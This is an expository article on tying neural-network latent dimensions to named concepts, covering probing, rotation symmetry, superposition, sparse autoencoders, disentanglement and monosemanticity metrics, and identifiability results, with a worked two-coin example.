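# Tying Latent Dimensions to Named Concepts in Neural Networks

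## What it means for one dimension to stand for a concept

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on example data are close to the correct ones. In an image classifier, the first list contains pixel values and the last contains a score for each label. In a language model, the last list contains a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

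A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input, and its latent space is the space of all the activation vectors it can produce. A layer with 256 units (also called neurons), each of which outputs one number, has a latent space of 256 dimensions. A dimension, or axis, is one coordinate of that space. A direction is any line through the space, and most directions mix many dimensions. For example, "unit 3" is a direction, and so is "0.6 of unit 3 minus 0.8 of unit 41". The extent of an activation vector h along a direction w is wᵀh, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

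A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "formal tone". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines the word more widely to include reusable pieces of information that people have no word for. Networks may well contain such information, but it cannot serve as a label. Binding a concept to a dimension means making that dimension represent the concept, and ordinary training includes no step that does this.

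### Readable, in one place, in use

Calling unit 41 of a classifier its "striped" unit could mean that the layer contains enough information to separate striped inputs from plain ones. It could also mean that unit 41 holds that information by itself. Or it could mean that the network uses unit 41, so that changing its value changes the output much as adding or removing stripes would. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

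Researchers usually test the claim about information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations and a set of concept labels. A linear probe computes wᵀh + b from the activations h and predicts "striped" when the result is above zero. If it does well on new examples, the layer contains the information. The weights w are normally spread over many units, so a good probe usually identifies a direction rather than a single dimension. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether the network uses that direction. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this disconnect between the probe and the original network as one of the method's main limitations.

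Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can read a concept from a vector even when replacing that vector doesn't change the network's prediction, and that replacing a vector can change the prediction even when probes read the concept from it poorly. They trained a small image network to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the predicted count changed. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector from which it makes its prediction. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping that vector changed the prediction only in the final layers. Probes read the count poorly from the middle-layer vectors for patches containing a shape, but copying one of these from a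 two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the prediction from 1 to 2.

The same warning applies beyond the toy task of counting squares. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier "amnesic probing" experiments, which deleted whatever a probe had found and then measured the network's performance. The probe's score was a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. The choice of probe matters as well. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes recovered their target, but interventions along the directions they found failed. Probes with a penalty on large weights, selected by their effect under intervention, were mostly faithful.

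### Why the axes are arbitrary by default

There is a basic reason not to expect a concept to sit on one axis. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a network of two layers with no nonlinear function between them:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Let O be a rotation matrix, which turns the latent space without changing any length or angle. Rotate the first layer's output, and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights:

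f(x) = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

The two matrices in brackets are new weights. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but every unit between the layers now represents something different.

Suppose unit a responds only to stripes, unit b responds only to fur, and the next layer computes 2a + b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the units u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2. Neither of these stands for stripes, but the next layer can still get the same result by computing (3u − v)/√2 = 2a + b. A linear probe could still find the stripes, because it can absorb the rotation into its weights too. Rotation therefore destroys the match between concepts and units but leaves the concepts just as readable. Since the outputs are identical, the training loss is too, so training on that loss gives the network no reason to prefer units that match concepts.

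The argument also applies to large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, that later layers read. *ARO* (2026) states that the model still computes the same function if one shared rotation is applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, from the input embedding to the output layer.

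### What can favour particular axes

Nonlinear functions break the symmetry when they act on each unit separately. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same pair by 45 degrees, as above, gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU reduces to (0, 0). No later layer can recover the lost signal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a layer's axes a privileged basis. The architecture encourages concepts to line up with units there, but they stress that it does not guarantee this.

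Brown and colleagues tested how much the choice of axes matters in a trained image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained everything above it. The upper layers could not recover, and the damage was about as bad as leaving the frozen layers untrained. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the activation function causes activations to align with particular axes. When the activation functions were built to act along a different set of axes, the activations clustered around the new ones.

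The training algorithm is a second source. Most large models train with Adam, which sets each weight's step size using the squares of its past gradients. Squaring numbers individually and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating them first, so Adam's path depends on the axes even where the loss does not. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained transformers that started out identical except for a rotation inside their attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The rotation did not change what the models computed. Under plain gradient descent the copies remained functionally the same. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that govern attention differed by 56 per cent.

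Measurements so far have found some alignment between concepts and individual dimensions in real language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) took 12 models and matched the residual-stream units of one with the best-correlated units of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in all 12 pairs, and similar gaps appeared when they matched units to linguistic properties such as grammaticality or emotional tone. The gap was near zero before training and grew as training went on. The best rotation they could find did far better than the native axes on nearly every target. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the residual-stream axes of separately trained transformers differ, to a first approximation, by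 a random rotation. The two findings are probably compatible, since a 0.02 advantage in correlation leaves most of the meaning unaligned with the axes.

### The Network Dissection experiment

The best-known test of whether single units are especially meaningful is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Earlier work had reported that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves, and the paper checked this by counting how many of each matched a concept.

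"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) introduced a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit in a convolutional layer (one whose units each scan the whole image), it took the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The unit's score for a concept was the area the two sets of regions shared divided by the total area they covered. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

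They then took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation to the layer's output. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it and then compute what the original did. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, reports that retraining the upper layers gave 51.7 per cent accuracy on rotated features and 51.9 per cent on unrotated ones.

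Zhou and colleagues rotated after the nonlinear function, where the next matrix can undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated before it, so the failure they saw does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' result.

The experiment shows that the native axes of that network were special, but it is weaker evidence about any single unit. A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since a "detector" may share only 4% of the combined area with its concept. The method also scores each unit alone, so a unit can pass even if many others carry the same concept. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) make this objection in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, arguing that units that line up with a concept do not provably contain all the network's information about it.

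### More concepts than dimensions

Even a layer with a privileged basis may have too few axes to give each concept its own. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. If each concept i has a unit vector wᵢ and a strength xᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, then reading off concept 1 with w₁ gives x₁ + x₂(w₁ᵀw₂) + …, where every term after the first is interference. Interference is zero when the directions are at right angles, but a space of n dimensions can hold only n such directions, while the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

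Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, one per axis, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, one active feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's reading, but the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference if two features seldom occur together.

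The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that units can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. If the hypothesis is right, binding is limited, because rotating a two-dimensional space cannot give each of five concepts its own axis. Giving every concept a pure axis would require adding dimensions or representing fewer concepts.

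Sparse autoencoders add dimensions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. The sparse version (SAE) takes an activation vector h, encodes it as a much longer list z in which few entries are active, and decodes z into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises error in the copy. The second, weighted by λ, is the sum of the absolute values in z, and it pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of z has its own direction in the original space, and people hope that it will correspond to one concept. But an SAE learns its dimensions first, and someone has to find names for them afterwards. Some of the search for new directions may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as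 those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task.

### From independent codes to named axes

The goal of having one component for each factor is older than deep learning. In 1989 Horace Barlow and co-workers proposed ways to find a factorial code, which re-encodes data without loss so that its components are statistically independent. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this into a training rule for networks, in which each unit learns to be as hard as possible to predict from the others. But components can be independent without matching any concept a person would name.

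Work on generative models, which produce new images or other data from a latent vector, revived the aim under the name of disentanglement, meaning that each dimension varies with only one concept. InfoGAN (2016) and β-VAE (2017) added terms to the training loss to encourage this without concept labels, but a later theorem showed that no such method can guarantee it without further assumptions. Network Dissection was used to look for dimensions that could be named in trained classifiers. In 2020, Chen and colleagues instead assigned chosen concepts to chosen axes during training, a method called concept whitening. Work on language models came last, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) dates the first SAEs on their activations to 2023 and the move to the largest models to 2024. Work on axes with names fixed in advance has followed.

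People want named dimensions so that they can read, correct or remove a concept, and each use has stricter requirements than the one before. A doctor or an auditor can read a concept's value from its dimension instead of training a probe, provided the value tracks that concept and little else. Correcting a concept means setting its value by hand when the network has misjudged it, so that the later layers compute a new output. This works only if those layers use the dimension. Removing a concept, for instance so that a hiring model cannot take an applicant's sex into account, requires more than setting one dimension to zero if the other dimensions still carry the same information.

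## Tests that a dimension matches its concept

Most tests of binding compare a layer's activations with labels for the concepts in each input and produce a score. Different tests often give conflicting scores, and an example small enough to work out by hand shows how.

Toss two fair coins independently and record each result as +1 or −1. The results, C and D, are the concepts. A layer with z₁ = C and z₂ = D gives each concept its own dimension. Rotating that layer by 45 degrees gives

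u = (C + D)/√2

v = (D − C)/√2

A linear probe still recovers C exactly, because (u − v)/√2 = C. But u is √2 when both coins are +1, −√2 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ, so it does not represent either coin alone. A test of binding must therefore score the rotated layer worse than the original.

### AUC as a purity score

The simplest test ranks inputs by their activation on one dimension and scores the ranking by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random input with the concept ranks above a random input without it, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and chance is 0.5. Chen and colleagues used AUC to measure the purity of axes assigned by concept whitening. For each of 14 concepts, such as "airplane", they computed a one-versus-rest score by comparing test images of that concept with images of 79 others. For an ordinary network, they reported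 the AUC of the best-scoring unit.

In the coin example, z₁ has an AUC of 1 for C, and u has an AUC of 0.875 for both C and D. Judged only on its AUC for C, u would look like a good, slightly noisy detector of C.

AUC measures how well a dimension detects its own concept, and purity also requires that the dimension respond to nothing else. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with three units assigned to three independent concepts. Each unit had an AUC above 0.999 for its own concept, but 0.63 to 0.67 for the other two, where a pure unit would have about 0.5. They also trained a whitened network that met all of Chen and colleagues' purity criteria, but they could still predict any of three digit concepts from any of its latent dimensions. This is partly because the AUC is computed from one summary number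 per dimension, while the later layers receive a map of values, one for each part of the image.

The choice of comparison images matters too. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. An axis like that can score well if few of the comparison images show the sky.

### Mutual information gap

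The mutual information between a concept c and a dimension z is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about c:

I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed finding the two dimensions that share the most information with a concept and taking the difference:

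gap(c) = (I₁ − I₂) / H(c)

For a concept c, let I₁ be the largest mutual information that any dimension has with c, and I₂ the second largest. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the average of (I₁ − I₂)/H(c) over all concepts, where H(c) is the entropy of c. It lies between 0 and 1.

C shares 1 bit with z₁ and none with z₂, so its gap is 1. After the rotation, u determines C when u is √2 or −√2, which happens half the time. When u is 0, C is equally likely to be +1 or −1. So u and v each share 0.5 bit with C, and the gap is 0. Chen, Li and colleagues chose the gap over the largest value alone to penalise rotations like this and layers that store the same concept twice.

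MIG tests whether each concept is encoded in a single dimension, but not whether that dimension also encodes other concepts. Suppose z₁ = 2C + D and z₂ is always 0. Each of the four possible values of z₁ identifies the state of both coins, and z₂ contains no information, so MIG is 1 even though z₁ encodes both coins. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this failure on a simple dataset of movements, where the experimenters had to exclude such cases by hand.

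Correlated concepts cause the opposite error. If the coins agree 90 per cent of the time, then D alone gives 0.53 bits of information about C. The original layer, with z₁ = C and z₂ = D, still matches the concepts exactly, but its MIG falls to 0.47. One remedy is to calculate the score that the true concepts would get as dimensions and compare the model's score with it. *SimVAE* (2019) does this for generative models trained on simulators with correlated inputs.

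### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A different family of scores starts from a probe that predicts every concept from the whole layer. Eastwood and Williams proposed it in 2018, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended it. Let Rᵢⱼ be the share of the prediction of concept j that depends on dimension i, so that the shares for each concept add up to 1. With K concepts and L dimensions:

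- Disentanglement of dimension i is 1 minus the entropy of row i of R, after rescaling the row to add up to 1 and using logarithms to base K. It is 1 if the dimension matters for one concept only. The layer's score is an average weighted by each dimension's total importance.
- Completeness of concept j is 1 minus the entropy of column j, to base L. It is 1 if the probe needs only one dimension for that concept.
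- Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

For the rotated coins, a linear probe weights u and v equally when predicting each coin, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0 and informativeness is 1. With z₁ = 2C + D, completeness is 1 but disentanglement is 0, which reveals the problem that MIG does not detect. Eastwood and colleagues proved that if all three scores are 1 with a linear probe, and there are as many dimensions as concepts, then the dimensions equal the concepts up to order and sign.

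Below that ideal, the scores depend heavily on the probe and the measure of importance. Eastwood and colleagues scored several representations of photographs of a robot arm, including the raw pixels. The pixels had a disentanglement of 0.22 with a small neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A β-VAE, a model designed to disentangle, scored 0.46 and 0.39 with the same two probes. The probes therefore rank the pixels and the β-VAE in opposite orders. Published scores are comparable only if they were computed the same way. For example, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) fitted boosted decision trees to 10,000 training points and tested them on 5,000 in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*.

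### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed two scores for concepts that may be correlated. The oracle impurity score asks whether a dimension predicts other concepts any better than its own concept's true label would. For each dimension i and concept j, a small nonlinear network tries to predict j from i alone, and its test AUC becomes entry (i, j) of a k × k "purity matrix" π. The appendix to *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* specifies one hidden layer of 32 units, which trains on 80 per cent of the original test data and is scored on the rest. Repeating the procedure with the true labels in place of the activations gives the oracle matrix π*. The score is

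OIS = 2‖π − π*‖ / k

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

For independent coins, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The rotated layer's matrix has 0.875 everywhere, which gives an impurity of 0.56. If the coins agree 90 per cent of the time, D's label predicts C with an AUC of 0.9, and z₂ = D predicts C equally well, so the impurity stays at 0.

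A harder case for the older scores is z₁ = C + 0.1D and z₂ = D + 0.1C. The sign of z₁ gives C, and its exact value gives D. The table shows the scores for each version of the coins. Disentanglement and completeness are computed from boosted decision trees that split importance equally between two equally useful dimensions.

| Activations | AUC of first dimension for C | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Oracle impurity (0 is best) |
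|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = C, z₂ = D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| z₁ = 2C + D, z₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| z₁ = C + 0.1D, z₂ = D + 0.1C | 1 | 0, or 1 if estimated with two bins | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| z₁ = C, z₂ = D, coins agree 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, a tree can predict C perfectly by splitting z₁ at zero, so it gives z₂ no importance and the hidden copy of D doesn't affect the score. The exact MIG is 0. But people often estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins, and coarse bins erase the small differences that carry D.

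Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a larger version of this case. They generated 3,000 examples of five mildly correlated on-or-off concepts. In the pure version, each dimension took a random value between 0.95 and 1 when its concept was on and between 0 and 0.05 when it was off. In the impure version, they divided each of those ranges into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to record the other four concepts, so each dimension contained all five. MIG was 99.93 per cent for both versions, and disentanglement fell only from 99.99 to 99.50 per cent, but oracle impurity rose from 4.7 to 22.6 per cent.

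Even that rise understates the problem, because the formula would give about 75 per cent if the helper networks had extracted all the information in the impure version. The authors report that the score is robust to the choice of helper network, but a low score can still mean that a small network failed to find the information. The score also combines two faults, since it rises both when a dimension predicts its own concept poorly and when another concept intrudes.

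Oracle impurity examines one dimension at a time, so it cannot detect a concept spread over several dimensions. The niche impurity score is meant to detect such concepts. It removes every dimension whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. It then averages the classifier's AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining dimensions carry no information about the concept. The original coins score 0.5 and the rotated ones about 0.65. Unlike oracle impurity, the niche score does not subtract the score that the true labels would give, so a perfect layer scores about 0.58 when the coins agree 90 per cent of the time. In the five-concept experiment, the versions' niche scores differed only modestly, at 66 and 72 per cent.

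Later work measures leakage more directly, by asking how much a concept's dimension reveals about the task beyond the concept's true value.

### Testing whether the network uses a dimension

All of these scores, like a probe's accuracy, depend only on activations and labels. If z₁ = C but the later layers multiply z₁ by zero, z₁ still gets perfect scores, although changing it would not affect the output. Testing whether the network uses a dimension therefore requires an intervention, which changes the dimension's value and measures the effect on the output.

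Chen and colleagues measured a concept's importance by shuffling the values on its axis among the test images and dividing the new loss by the original loss. A ratio near 1 means that the axis contributes little or nothing. Shuffling the "airplane" axis impaired recognition of airfields but not of bedrooms. This shows that the network uses the axis, but not that it uses the airplane content, because shuffling disturbs everything the axis encodes.

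The rotated coins show why side effects matter. When both coins are +1, u = √2 and v = 0. Setting u to −√2 turns C into −1, but it also turns D into −1. An experimenter who was trying to change C and measured only C would count this as a success. A fair report therefore includes the change in the target concept, the changes in other concepts and in general output quality, the strength of the intervention, and the result of the same intervention on a baseline such as the network's original units.

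Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, come close to this standard. They used five methods to try to erase concepts, such as a news topic or a part of speech, from two language models, intervening on either the model's own units or those of SAEs. For each attempt, they subtracted the average fall in accuracy on other concepts from the fall on the target, and they recorded the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The SAE did better than the original units in all 40 comparisons with AURA, which weakens units according to how well they detect the concept. It did better in 38 with their own method, which weakens an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept, but in only 19 when they set the chosen units to zero. The SAE's advantage thus depended on how they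 intervened, which a single test would not have revealed. The subtraction can mislead by itself, since a difference of 30 points could mean falls of 30 and 0 or of 90 and 60, but an appendix gives the separate figures.

The strength of a change needs similar care, because a large enough change to almost any unit will disrupt a network. One way to keep it reasonable is to use values that real inputs produce. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this when comparing two image classifiers that predict a label from a short list of concept units, one with units limited to the range from 0 to 1 and the other with unlimited units. In the unlimited classifier, they turned a concept "off" or "on" by setting its unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its normal values. The two classifiers had similar accuracy on both the concepts and the task, but correcting concepts to their true values improved the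 limited one and made the unlimited one worse. The unlimited one also had higher impurity scores. The researchers saw the same pattern between two classifiers with unlimited units, so the difference in how they intervened does not explain it.

### Monosemanticity scores for sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit can meet one of the criteria in use and fail another. It treats coherent activating inputs and reliable detection of a concept as inconclusive evidence. On its account, a monosemantic unit must correspond to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. Recent scores mostly measure the kinds of evidence that the paper calls inconclusive, so it matters what their designers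 checked them against.

Two of the scores use concept labels. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, find the unit that best predicts a concept with a single threshold, and call its accuracy a₀. They then remove that unit and find the accuracy a₁ of the best one left. The local part of their score is 2(a₀ − a₁), which is high when no other unit can replace the first. The global part is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting a decision tree use more units. The full score is

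a₀ × (local + global) / 2

averaged over concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* reports 0.27 for an ordinary SAE and 0.52 for one trained with concept labels. The supporting evidence is that the second SAE was also better at steering a language model's output on all four tests, for instance with a success rate of 0.72 against 0.64 for Shakespearean style. That compares only two kinds of SAE. The scale is also awkward, because a layer with no information about a balanced concept has a₀ = a₁ = 0.5 and scores 0.25. The rotated coins score 0.33.

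Fereidouni and colleagues instead compare the distributions of a unit's activations under different concepts, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They average it over all units in a layer. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average was 0.41 for the language model's own units, 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 units and 0.68 for one with about 65,000. Their erasure experiments support the score, at least for the gentler interventions. The score still calls for caution, because a unit that fires for only one concept automatically gets 1, which can favour units that hardly ever fire. Also, for two equally common values, the distance is the square root of the mutual information, so u, which mixes both coins equally, would score 0.71 for either coin.

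Labels take a lot of work to collect, and an SAE may have tens of thousands of units. So Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit. To compare the score with human judgement, they asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 per cent when the two sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other, and 93.5 per cent when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

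The score depends on the model that supplies the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the average similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and 0.07 for the image model DINOv3, so CLIP gave consistently higher monosemanticity scores. Their alternative needs no outside model. It takes pairs of images that activate a unit, lists the SAE units active for each image, and divides the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one.

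Their score correlated across units with the similarity score of Pach and colleagues at above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3. They also deleted the SAE unit most important for recognising a class and measured the fall in accuracy on that class. Across SAEs, this fall correlated with their score at between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the base model. The similarity score correlated more strongly with the fall for two of the three base models and less strongly for CLIP. They compared the scores only with the fall in the target class, so the result is weak evidence that the deletions were precise. Shared context may also raise their score. For example, a unit for bird wings can score well because beaks and feathers activate other units in the same images.

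Neither label-free score can confirm that a unit matches its label, since neither depends on the label. Pach and colleagues found a unit that fires for close-up pictures of koalas. Its score is 0.9, and would still be 0.9 if its label were "airplane".

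## Choosing and labelling the concepts

Photographs alone don't show which properties people have words for, so a training algorithm can learn those properties only if someone chooses the concepts and supplies examples of them. Unsupervised disentanglement methods are meant to avoid part of this work by first finding the underlying factors of the data, such as an object's size or colour, which people then name.

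### Learning factors without labels

The best-known method of this kind is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network turns an input x into a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each latent dimension. The model draws a latent vector z at random from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and variances, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct x from z. Training maximises

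E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution called the prior. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from the prior. For each dimension it equals ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1), which is zero if the dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 for every input and so carries no information. Every dimension that does carry information adds a penalty, weighted by β. *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations* (2023) describes the result as an adjustable balance between accurate reconstruction and a simple code. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) reported that this penalty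 led to disentangled dimensions when the data sampled every factor densely.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from the data alone. Suppose that two or more independent factors z generate the data and have a probability density. Then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z. A decoder that first inverts f can generate the same data from f(z). An algorithm that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish z from f(z), and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other.

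The standard Gaussian gives the simplest example. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The variables u and v are again independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, but raising u makes the object both larger and brighter. The β-VAE's prior fits (u, v) exactly as well as it fits size and brightness.

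The two coins from the previous section are different because, after their rotation, v must be 0 whenever u is √2. The rotated values are therefore no longer independent, and an algorithm that looks for independent components could reject them. This test does not work for continuous factors, because we can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretch, which gives a function f of the kind the theorem describes. The theorem therefore also covers factors with a uniform distribution, which a plain rotation would change.

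A method can still succeed in practice if its built-in preferences happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues looked for such methods by training more than 12,000 models. They ran each of six methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets of simple images, such as rendered cars and flat shapes. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. They used the true factors to compute six disentanglement scores.

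On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

Training many models and keeping the best requires labels, because quantities that can be measured without them, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that scored well in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 per cent of trials with a new seed on the same dataset and disentanglement score. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score changed too.

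Locatello and colleagues also found that, for most of the methods, stronger penalties generally reduced dependence among the randomly drawn values of z but increased it among the means μᵢ, which people use as the representation. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

### What limited supervision adds

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that a very small number of labels was enough to select good models after unsupervised training, and that adding the same labels to the training loss worked even better. Both methods still worked when the labels were imprecise or covered only some of the factors.

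Paired examples carry less information. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) considers pairs of images labelled with the attribute that differs, but not with how much it differs. In the Gaussian example, two images that differ only in size differ in z₁ but not in z₂, whereas u and v both change. Requiring one coordinate to stay fixed would therefore rule out the rotation. According to the paper, this approach is not guaranteed to separate every factor in general, and a model trained to reconstruct its inputs may fail to separate them if its code has too many dimensions.

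An auxiliary variable is extra data recorded with each input, such as its source. Suppose the photographs come from two factories, and the second factory's products vary more in size, so that z₁ has a variance of 4 there instead of 1. The covariance of u and v is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0 for the first factory and −1.5 for the second. Only rotations that swap or flip the original axes keep the coordinates uncorrelated for both factories. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) credits the general result to work by Hyvärinen and colleagues in 2019. The result requires that the factors be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that the variable change their distributions enough. Results of this kind usually leave the order of the factors undetermined, and each factor may still be stretched or squeezed.

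Newer identifiability results make assumptions about how the factors produce the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) identifies the factors without labels if two conditions hold. Small changes to different factors must alter the output in directions at right angles to one another, and every combination of factor values must be possible. For example, if size and brightness can each take any value between −1 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, in which the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other, so the rotated axes break the second condition. That condition still allows some correlation. In the paper's example of altitude and temperature, high places can usually be cold as long as warm high places are possible.

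Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by their effects on the data, and their results hold even when the factors are statistically dependent. They identify subspaces, which can have several dimensions, so a factor may still lack an axis of its own. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) recovers concepts by comparing classes of data and makes few assumptions about how concepts produce the data. But the classes must differ enough in their concepts, and identification can fail if the classes lack concepts unique to them.

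For language models, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat each concept zᵢ as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past and present tense. They show that, under three conditions, a model's representation of a text x is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

The bracket lists the log-probabilities of every value of every concept, and the matrix A mixes them. The conditions are that the model's output weights vary enough between tokens, that the text almost completely determines the concepts, and that any two next tokens imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. The last condition is hard to meet, since "Paris" and "enzyme" suggest different topics. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each token relates to only a few concepts. Even under these conditions, many ways of undoing the mixture fit equally well,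 particularly when there are more concepts than dimensions. They therefore also assume that few concepts are active in any one text.

Most of these conditions concern the process that generated the data, which is usually unknown for real photographs and text. The theorems give reason to expect a method to work when its conditions are plausible, but they can't confirm that a particular dimension is right.

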